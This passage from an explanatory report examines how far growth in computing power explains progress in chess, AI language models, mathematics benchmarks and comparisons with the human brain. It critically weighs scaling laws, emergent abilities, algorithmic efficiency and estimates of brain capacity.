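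In every field, steady gains needed exponential growth in computing power. In chess, for example, each further 242 Elo points took ten times as much computing as the last. A straight line fits the chess ratings well, although Hamming's rule that every tenfold change produces fundamentally new effects would suggest sudden jumps. The new effects came when steady improvement passed an outside benchmark, such as Kasparov's rating.

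The percentages in the third column are less impressive than they look, because computing power rose over the same decades as almost everything else in these fields. If better ideas alone had raised chess ratings by 40 points a year, computing power would still appear to explain most of the improvement, because it was growing too. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures for computing include the changes in algorithms needed to use the added power.

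To guard against this problem, they also tested whether larger increases in computing went with larger improvements from one observation to the next. The results, in the last column of the table, are much weaker except in protein folding, where there were only four changes to compare. The researchers call this a more demanding test because programmers may need years to take advantage of a new machine. That is reasonable, but it also means that the new machine does not produce the improvement by itself.

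Thompson and colleagues therefore rely mainly on engineers' own tests. For example, the US weather agency can let a calculation that should take one hour run for two, to find out whether a computer twice as fast would give a better forecast. Such tests are good evidence that computing helps, but they don't show how much of the improvement since the 1950s came from it.

In protein folding, the researchers did have results from one program, Rosetta, run with different amounts of computing. Their regression table implies that ten times as much computing raised its score by 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, depending on the difficulty of the protein. Their text gives 3% to 8%, which doesn't match the table. If the table is right, most of the 6.7-point gain in the main analysis came from differences between programs. That analysis covers only five systems, including both versions of Google DeepMind's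 AlphaFold, which used quite different methods from most earlier programs.

The oil result is the least convincing. Successful wells become harder to find as companies use up the easy locations, and the researchers estimate that this lowered BP's success rate by 14 percentage points a year. Between 1999 and 2020, that adds up to a fall of more than 290 percentage points. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold over the same period, which by their estimates should have raised the rate by nearly 230 points. A success rate cannot change by more than 100 points, so the study cannot have separated the two effects well.

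### Does intelligence grow in proportion to hardware?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) uses these results to dispute the hypothesis that AI systems able to improve themselves would quickly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, because exponential growth in computing has brought linear gains at best. He notes that the number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

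One reply is that the linear pattern depends partly on the units. A temperature error can't fall below zero, and a protein score or a drilling success rate can't rise above 100%, so gains on these measures couldn't grow exponentially for long, however much computers improved. Elo ratings have no upper limit, but they are logarithmic. A gain of 242 points multiplies a player's odds by about four. If we measured strength by the odds against a fixed opponent, ten times the computing would make a chess program about four times as strong. Exponential growth in computing would then bring exponential growth in strength, though at a slower rate.

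Thorstad expects the objection that these measures track intelligence imperfectly, and invites objectors to supply better ones. The odds of winning at chess do grow exponentially, but they are not obviously a better measure of intelligence, and they still show diminishing returns because the gain is fourfold, not tenfold. This refutes the assumption that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware, but it doesn't establish that intelligence grows only linearly. Even linear gains can matter a great deal in practice, since a few hundred Elo points may decide whether a program beats the world champion.

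### Thirty years at a million instructions a second

Moravec attributed AI's slow progress to weak computers. Computers became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but by his account AI programs ran at about one million instructions a second (1 MIPS) throughout. Funding fell as the number of research groups grew, so the groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program roughly doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles.

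If Moravec was right, fields that had fast computers before 1990 should have progressed by then, and chess did. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and the programs improved steadily. But chess has fixed rules and clear results, so programmers can easily tell whether a change has helped. It might have progressed faster than the rest of AI even on equal hardware.

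Moravec's account also suggests that weak machines should have allowed little progress, but the record is mixed. LeCun's network learned to read zip codes in 1989, before the growth in computing that Moravec describes. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel's checkers program already learned from experience how to judge positions, but it was weaker than its later reputation suggested. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues write that it won a single game against a capable player in 1963, and that people eventually claimed it had solved checkers.

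Weak computers seem to have limited the use of these methods on large or urgent tasks more than they limited their invention. Moravec describes vision programs that could find three-dimensional objects in a cluttered scene but took about an hour at 10 MIPS. At 10,000 MIPS, the same work would take 3.6 seconds, fast enough for a robot to pick something up. He also reports that cars with about 100 MIPS of computing power had followed roads on long trips. Sandberg says computers became fast enough for self-driving cars in 2006, years after those trips, so the threshold for driving was probably less sharp than Sandberg suggests.

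It is hard to tell how much hardware contributed to progress in speech recognition. Sphinx II, a 1992 program from Carnegie Mellon University, could recognize speech from any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with special circuits that added another 100 MIPS. It had also learned from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers, using statistical methods that replaced many hand-written rules. Because hardware, data and methods all improved together, we cannot tell from the program's history how well it would have worked with only one or two of these improvements.

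Slow computers also make programs harder to develop, as with chess engines. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The run took five weeks at 50 MIPS. At 1 MIPS, with enough memory, it would have taken nearly five years. Somebody might have waited that long for a single proof, but hardly anyone could develop a program if every test took years. In the historical record, the benefit of faster testing looks like an improvement in software. Where there was a hardware overhang, it is just as easy to give hardware too much credit, because the record shows only that people first did the task on a newer machine.

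## What more computing has changed in trained AI systems

Researchers can test hardware's contribution more cleanly with neural networks than with the historical record, because they can train the same kind of network with different amounts of computing and compare the results.

### Training GPT-4 on ENIAC

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023. This total is the model's *training compute*. At 5,000 operations a second, ENIAC would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ years to do that many operations, nearly 10,000 times the age of the universe. A computer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about 240 days, and LineShine would take about 110 days at the speed it reached in its ranking test.

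Epoch AI calculated the figure from the training hardware and training time, and labels it low-precision. Real computers also don't run at full speed throughout training, though AI companies partly offset this by using numbers shorter than 64 bits. A tenfold error would not change the conclusion about ENIAC, but for LineShine it could mean three years instead of 110 days.

The same job needs far more memory than ENIAC had. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, has 405 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter: its value, the latest correction and running averages of past corrections. The total is 6.5 terabytes, about 78 billion times ENIAC's electronic memory but only 0.05% of LineShine's. It would fill about 200 billion punched cards,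 and the operators would have to punch a new set after every round of corrections. The training text and the results of intermediate calculations need additional storage.

This difference is practical, because ENIAC could carry out the same operations and produce the same model with enough punched cards and time. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether a larger training run produces a model that behaves in a new way.

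### Smaller errors from larger training runs

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. If it gives the actual next token a probability of 5%, its *loss* on that token is −ln 0.05, or about 3. Researchers average the loss over many tokens, and a lower average means better predictions.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI popularised the term *scaling laws* for the regular way in which loss falls as networks and their training data grow. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used formula, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2022:

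L(N, D) = e + a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the other values to measurements. The constant e is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can always predict what word a writer will choose next. The term a/Nᵅ is the extra loss from having a limited network, and b/Dᵝ is the extra loss from having limited text. A larger network trained on the same text reduces only a/Nᵅ, so beyond some size, making the network larger lowers the loss very little.

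Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. As compute grows, the best choice of N and D keeps the two extra terms in a fixed ratio, and the extra loss falls as compute to the power −αβ/(α + β). If α and β are both 0.3, for example, N and D should each grow as the square root of compute, and the exponent is −0.15.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 in small experiments and took the irreducible loss e to be 1.9. The table applies these values to a model that starts with an extra loss of 2.5. The last column converts the total loss into a kind of average of the probability the model gives the correct token.

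| Training compute | Extra loss | Total loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 4.40 | 1.2% |
| 10 times | 2.02 | 3.92 | 2.0% |
| 100 times | 1.63 | 3.53 | 2.9% |
| 1,000 times | 1.32 | 3.22 | 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.69 | 2.59 | 7.5% |
| no limit | 0 | 1.90 | 15% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the extra loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute. With Hoffmann's exponent of 0.154, halving it takes only about 90 times as much. The two exponents come from different training text and different ways of dividing it into tokens, so the rate of improvement is not a fixed property of neural networks. In both cases, more computing reduces average prediction error gradually, with diminishing returns and no sudden jump.

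### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Most people use a language model for tasks such as translating a sentence or solving a problem, not for its average prediction error. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some of these abilities appear abruptly as models grow. *Emergence* (2025) quotes the definition they used, which says emergence occurs when quantitative changes "result in qualitative changes in behavior". In this report's terms, they were claiming a difference in behaviour.

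The researchers looked for abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. Typically, they put a few worked examples and a new question into a model's input. Models below some size did no better than guessing, while larger ones did much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation and specialised programming among the tasks that showed this pattern.

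In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer (not the Schaeffer of the checkers project) and colleagues argued that the jumps might come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Accuracy per digit can therefore improve steadily while the test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scores with smoother measures, many of the jumps disappeared.

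This explains why a score can jump without any sudden change inside the model, but the jump still matters in practice. An accountant has no use for a total with nine correct digits out of ten, so for an accountant the model goes from useless to useful over a short range of sizes.

Progress on a test can also look sudden because the test covers only a narrow range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests, and gave each model a number for capability and each test a number for difficulty. A model scores about 50% when the two numbers are equal, close to zero when the test is far too hard and close to 100% when it is far too easy. On this scale, capability grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, and most of the jumps on individual tests average out. But the method assumes that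 a single number can describe a model, so it would tend to hide an ability that appeared suddenly and had little to do with the others.

Newer experiments suggest that some jumps in ability are not caused by how models are scored. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and tested how well models learned the facts in them. Learning improved abruptly once models reached a certain size, and also once biographies made up a certain share of the mixture. Both jumps remained when the researchers measured loss, which has no pass-or-fail cutoff. The second jump came from a change in the training text, so such thresholds aren't always thresholds in computing power.

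Chance also affects whether a network acquires an ability. Training starts from random parameter values. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared networks that differed only in such random choices. On some tasks, the networks fell into two groups, one that did well and one that failed. Larger networks were more likely to do well. If 10% of runs succeed at one size, 50% at the next and 90% at the one after, the chance of success rises gradually, but somebody who trains a single network at each size will see a sudden jump, and somebody who repeats the experiment may see it at a different size.

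*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that language models gained abilities abruptly, at unpredictable times during training, when they learned which earlier tokens they had to draw on for the task. The study used models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten versions of each size that started from different random values. Two networks with the same design and the same training compute can therefore differ in what they can do. More computing makes an ability more likely to appear but is not strictly required, since a small network may by chance gain an ability that a larger one lacks. The largest of these models has about a thousandth as many parameters as Llama 3.1-405B, so the pattern may be different in the models people use.

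The word "emergent" has also caused some confusion. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers use it for any ability that developers did not deliberately train, such as reasoning by analogy, even if the ability improved gradually. Other researchers attribute the original jumps to larger models' better use of the examples in their input and to later training to follow instructions. David Krakauer and colleagues, whose argument the survey summarises, think the dispute over scoring misses the main issue. They want evidence that the network's internal organisation has changed, since otherwise "emergence" may mean only that somebody was surprised. By that standard, the 2026 study is better evidence than a graph of test scores, because it links a change in performance to a specific change inside the network.

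*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports that performance on particular tasks remains hard to forecast, even with carefully chosen measures. A company can estimate the loss of a model 100 times as large as its current one fairly well, but it cannot reliably predict which tasks the model will be able to do.

### Methods that gain from faster hardware

The AI researcher Richard Sutton made the best-known argument for the importance of computing power in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that general methods that can use more computing eventually outperform methods that build in what people know about a problem. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, he wrote, researchers first made progress by putting their own knowledge into programs, but methods based on search or learning that used much more computing later outperformed those programs.

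Sutton's advice is about which ideas to pursue when computers keep getting faster. Search and learning are themselves ideas, though people sometimes read the essay as saying that only hardware matters. His advice implies that a method's value depends on how much hardware is available.

Gundlach and colleagues tested something close to this by comparing transformers with *LSTMs*, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read. To bring the extra loss down to 3.4, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer. To bring it down to 2.5, which takes more computing for either network, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. The transformer's loss also fell with a larger exponent, so the two networks scale differently.

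Most of the other improvements tested, such as new ways of rescaling the numbers inside a network or encoding the order of the tokens, helped by about the same factor at every size. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to a transformer, predicted that a modern small transformer would be about 22 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

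The researchers then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a level they take as representative of notable models in 2023. They estimate that, at this level, the improvements since 2012 together reduced the computing needed by a factor of 3,360. Switching from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from a better balance between network size and training text. Developers following Kaplan's early scaling laws had made their networks too large for the amount of text. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be a factor of only about 20. Karpathy's rerun of a 1989 network showed that newer methods can help even a tiny network, but by these estimates developers with large computers gained far more from them than those with small ones.

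The figure of 3,360 depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in an exponent produces a large error at high compute. Developers have also spent years learning to train transformers well and largely abandoned LSTMs, so more careful tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% either way, the two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact factors are much less certain.

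If they are right, researchers on slow machines can easily overlook the methods that will matter most. At small scale the transformer looks useful but not revolutionary, and some other method might even do worse than its rivals on a small computer but better on a large one. Faster hardware would then let researchers both run the method and see that it is worth using.

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A company might train a series of ever larger transformers that activate only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues take this design to be about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any size. The company's advantage over ordinary transformers therefore stays the same from one model to the next, while its advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, only because the models keep getting larger.

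### How much comes from method?

Estimates of overall progress vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* analysed published results from hundreds of models. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with an estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, more than six times their own figure. One version of the paper implies that the transformer contributed a factor of about seven, but Gundlach and colleagues cite it as giving a factor of 60. Studies of published models, like the historical record, can't easily separate the effects of new methods from those of larger computers.

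Ho and colleagues tried to get around this by using the Llama models. Within one generation of Llama, Meta trained models of several sizes using the same methods and data, so the differences between them show the effect of more computing alone. From this, they estimated how much of the progress in other models could be explained by computing, and attributed the rest to methods. Their central estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. But the estimate varies widely depending on which of the three Llama generations is used, and the full range runs from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction.

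On Ho and colleagues' combined scale, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year. Better methods would have added about 0.3 units with no increase in training compute, so they account for a little over half of the progress. The full range for that figure is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the share could be anywhere from under a fifth to about nine tenths. They also assume that a new method saves the same proportion of computing at every size. They acknowledge that they lacked the data to test this, and Gundlach and colleagues dispute it.

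OpenAI's GPT-5 is a better model than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably used less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how OpenAI trained it. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further on tasks such as solving problems, a stage called *post-training*. Until 2024, most of them used about 100 times as much computing for the first stage as for the second. Developers then used new post-training techniques to teach models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques could cut the computing needed in the first stage tenfold without loss of performance.

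Ho and colleagues' scale allows a rough estimate of the gain from better training. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its "high" reasoning setting, scores 2.65. Based on the average of their three Llama results, closing that gap with computing alone would take about 28 times GPT-4.5's training compute. The lowest and highest results give a range of 16 to about 100 times. These figures probably overstate the gain from better training, because GPT-5 also did more computing for each answer.

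The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more computing to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on computing for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI apparently needed more hardware to find a method that uses less. Similarly, Stockfish's developers used thousands of years of processor time to produce a program that can run on a very slow computer.

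### Spending more on each answer

After training, a developer can still give a model more computing for each question. The model can use this *inference compute* to reason at greater length, make several attempts or use other programs. In theory, a transformer that writes out intermediate steps can solve problems that it cannot solve by answering at once, but the theorems don't establish how much this helps on real problems.

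In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presented a test based on questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a leading journal. A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four solved none.

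The budgets were not quite equal. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom charged Astra at the rates for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, and Astra's failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. The researchers corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices, which removed a third solution that had cost $405. The correction is imperfect because Astra could see its remaining budget, calculated at the wrong prices, and may have paced its work accordingly. Equal spending also doesn't mean equal computing, since prices per token differ between models.

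Luck is unlikely to explain Astra's lead over the older models, even though that lead rests on two successes out of 68. In further attempts run by Epoch AI, Astra solved these two problems every time, six out of six for one and four out of four for the other. All four older models failed on both. However, nobody gave the older models a larger budget to see whether they would catch up.

Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68.

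| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra found a way to construct sets whose largest number is below that minimum, whatever fraction is chosen.

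All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Epoch AI compares this with roughly $20,000 for the official run, but 65 failures at $545 or more each come to over $35,000. So spending at least six times as much produced three more solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more finds more solutions. That is true of these three problems, but 172 attempts on 56 others produced none. The extra attempts were also not a controlled experiment, because the researchers varied the budget, the number of attempts and the way they set up the model.

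The scores may understate Astra's ability in mathematics, since writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. On the other hand, a solution to an open problem doesn't have to contain a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to a known method.

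Quanta Magazine reports that many mathematicians have described recent results like these as a phase transition in what AI models can do. Astra's 3% on a fixed budget seems less dramatic, but it was soon out of date. Counting solutions from any source, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were in a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. AI companies have disclosed little about the computing behind their results in mathematics, so outsiders can't tell how much of this progress came from a better model and how much from larger budgets.

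### One model, two scores

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on what the model can remember from one step to the next. The test consists of simple games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. They score higher for using fewer actions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, found that people can solve all of the games. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scores 62.7% with one set of test software and 99.9% with another.

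ARC Prize's standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other version uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations to fit in the model's input. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so comparing scores within a single row is fairer.

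| Reasoning setting | Standard software | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7%, $26,000 | 98.6%, $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,000 | 98.4%, $18,000 |
| high | 54.8%, $41,000 | 99.9%, $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,000 | 98.4%, $19,000 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,000 | 98.0%, $21,000 |
| none | 35.2%, $50,000 | 96.7%, $23,000 |

With the memory features, Astra did better at every reasoning setting and cost less. On games it solved both with and without these features, it used 49% fewer tokens with them and finished about 3.7 times as fast. Under the standard software, it seems to have spent much of its effort repeating reasoning it had already done. More reasoning generally improved its results under that software, though the lowest setting above "none" did worse than no reasoning. With the memory features, the reasoning setting made little difference.

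Both columns use the same trained model, so training compute cannot explain the gap, and the better results did not need more inference compute. The gap comes mainly from software that makes better use of memory. In principle, a model could avoid the gap by writing everything it needs in its notes, but in practice it has to predict what will matter later.

News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard software, with which Astra scored 62.7%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the same kind of memory features tripled Sol's results. If that factor applied to the 7.8%, Sol would reach about 23%, far below both of Astra's scores. The newer model is clearly much better at these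 games, but the news comparison exaggerated the improvement.

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they solved, but it found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. A gradual improvement in working out the rules could therefore produce a sudden rise in the score. With the memory features and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. These games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. Its report also does not give Astra's training compute, and without that figure nobody can say how much of the improvement over Sol came from more hardware.

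## Measured comparisons of brains and silicon

ARC Prize compared people with AI models by counting the actions they took in a game. Researchers have also compared the hardware by measuring how fast neurons and transistors work and estimating how much a whole brain can do in a second.

### Neurons and processors

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons at junctions called *synapses*. If these signals push the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, the neuron *fires*, sending a brief electrical pulse along a fibre called the *axon*. The pulse triggers the release of chemicals at the synapses with other neurons. The human brain has a little under 100 billion neurons.

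The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared neurons and axons with electronic parts in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor's clock ticks about 2 billion times, ten million times as often. Pulses travel along axons at up to 120 metres a second, while processors can exchange signals at the speed of light, 2.5 million times as fast.

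The first ratio, ten million, compares different kinds of events. In one clock tick, a processor core does a few operations on a few numbers, but a neuron may combine signals from thousands of synapses before it fires. A chip that added up 1,000 inputs in pairs would need ten rounds of addition. Moravec also puts a neuron's top speed higher, at 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. With both corrections, the processor is about 200,000 times as fast as the neuron.

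In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the slowness of neurons to infer what kind of program a brain could run. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, yet people can recognise a face or a word in about half a second. If each step takes 5 milliseconds, half a second allows only 100 steps in sequence. Bostrom estimates about the same number for a whole second, or perhaps only a few dozen, which is reasonable because the pulse also has to travel to the next neuron and cross a synapse. A processor completes 2 billion clock ticks in a second. A face-recognition program with a million serial steps might run well on a computer, but the brain must use a different method, with many neurons working in parallel.

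This *hundred-step limit* applies to chains of neurons, not to how much each neuron does. The branches that receive a neuron's inputs can combine them in complicated ways, so one step may involve a lot of computing. The limit also grows with the time available. At 100 steps a second, a person who thinks for an hour has 360,000 steps, and with pencil and paper for the intermediate results, a person can follow any program. The limit is therefore a practical one, but it is severe, since Moravec estimates that people can carry out less than one computer instruction per second.

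### How large a brain can be

Slow axons also limit the size of a brain whose parts have to work closely together. Bostrom considers a system in which a signal can go from any part to any other and back within 10 milliseconds. In the 5 milliseconds available each way, a pulse on the fastest axons covers 60 centimetres, which limits the system to a sphere of that diameter, with a volume of 0.11 cubic metres. For an electronic system, he gives a volume of 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. A sphere of that volume is about 1,050 kilometres across, so he seems to have assumed signals at 70% of the speed of light, roughly their speed in optical fibre. At the full speed of light, the volume would be 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres.

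The human brain is well below the limit. Its volume is about 1.5 litres, that of a sphere 14 centimetres across, so a pulse needs to travel at only 28 metres a second to make the round trip in time.

A planet-sized computer could meet this deadline, but its parts would work much faster than signals could travel between them. Light travels only 15 centimetres in one tick of a 2 GHz clock, so a signal takes at least 100 ticks to cross a machine 15 metres wide. A fast pulse in a brain can travel four times the brain's width in the shortest interval between two firings of a neuron. By this measure, the brain is better connected than a supercomputer. Engineers have to keep data close to the processor that needs it, or the machine loses much of its advantage in serial speed while the processor waits for data.

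### Estimates of the brain's total capacity

Moravec estimated the brain's capacity from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. A retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each indicating an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and updates them about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement, so matching a retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

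Moravec's estimate is weak where it scales up from the retina to the whole brain. By his own figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would give 10¹² instructions a second. He used chess to support his higher figure. Deep Blue had about one thirtieth of the computing power he attributed to the brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to the game. But Hippke later estimated that a 1997 home computer could have played as well as Kasparov with better software. By Moravec's reasoning, that would make the brain thousands of times less powerful than he thought, so the chess comparison reflects the quality of the program at least as much as the power of the brain.

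Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The most common method counts signals passing through synapses. The physicist Max Tegmark multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and one firing a second to get 10¹⁵ signals a second. Ralph Merkle assumed 10¹⁵ synapses and ten signals a second through each, for a total of 10¹⁶. Carlsmith notes that about ten such estimates differ mainly in the numbers of synapses and firings they assume. Their rough agreement is weak evidence because they would all be wrong if the shared approach were wrong. Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per signal to cover interactions among a neuron's inputs, which gave an upper estimate of 10¹⁹ calculations a second.

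Another method starts from the brain's energy use, about 20 watts. At body temperature, Landauer's limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit, so 20 watts allows at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Carlsmith quotes a bound about twice as high, based on less energy per bit. The true number is probably far lower, because nothing suggests that neurons work close to Landauer's limit.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do everything the brain does, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He considers 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible for models of the brain's mechanisms. These figures assume the right software, and he warns that neuroscientists have no consensus.

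In a 2008 study for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom instead estimated what it would take to simulate a particular brain at each of several levels of detail. The last column below shows how long LineShine, running at the speed it reached in its ranking test, would take to simulate one second of brain activity if it had enough memory.

| What the simulation tracks | Operations per second | Memory | LineShine's time for one second |
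|---|---|---|---|
| groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 terabytes | 0.0005 seconds |
| each neuron's firing | 10¹⁸ | 8 petabytes | 0.5 seconds |
| voltages within each neuron | 10²² | 10 petabytes | 76 minutes |
| small molecules in each part of a neuron | 10²⁵ | 1,000 petabytes | 53 days |
| every molecule separately | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹¹ petabytes | 10¹⁷ years |

The second row should probably be 10¹⁹, since Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ connections, each updated 1,000 times a second with ten operations per update. That error is small compared with the 28 orders of magnitude between the first row and the last. Most of this range comes from uncertainty about how much detail a simulation needs. An informal poll at a workshop on simulating brains put the necessary level between the second row and the fourth, but attendees of such workshops are not a random sample of neuroscientists.

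Carlsmith compares his question to asking how many bricks it would take to build a bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. You could work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough without knowing the smallest number that would work. There is no clear answer to how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to, and a single figure for the brain's computing power has the same problem.

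### LineShine and GPT-4 on the same scale

LineShine's 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second is about 2,200 times Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ and 22 times the top of his plausible range. If the voltages inside neurons matter, LineShine is about 4,500 times too slow to keep up with a brain, although its 13 petabytes of memory would be enough. The largest AI data centres may well be faster, but even a machine 1,000 times as fast as LineShine would be too slow in that case.

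The comparison also depends on the test. LineShine's speed on HPCG, the test limited by memory access, is within Carlsmith's range instead of above it. Simulating a brain requires moving a lot of information between neurons, and Carlsmith notes that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in such work.

If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, there has been a hardware overhang of almost twenty years, since the first computers this fast appeared around 2008. At that speed, a brain would do about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used over 20 times as many to train GPT-4, which could write fluently on almost any subject but still made mistakes that few adults would make. Perhaps the brain does more than 10¹⁵ operations a second or learns much more from each one, but in either case the totals predict abilities poorly.

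### Memory and energy

Most of the brain's memory appears to be in its synapses, which become stronger or weaker with experience. Moravec assumed 100 trillion synapses with one byte each, or 100 terabytes. LineShine has 130 times as much memory. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate a much higher 8 petabytes for simulating each neuron's firing, because they assume ten times as many synapses and use eight bytes for each, partly to record which neurons it joins.

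Bostrom mentions an estimate of about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, in an adult, which is smaller than Moravec's by a factor of 800,000. The lower estimate presumably measures what people remember rather than what their synapses could hold. Bostrom also notes that people can keep only four or five items in mind at once, but warns against comparing this directly with a computer's memory, since an item can be anything from a digit to a familiar face.

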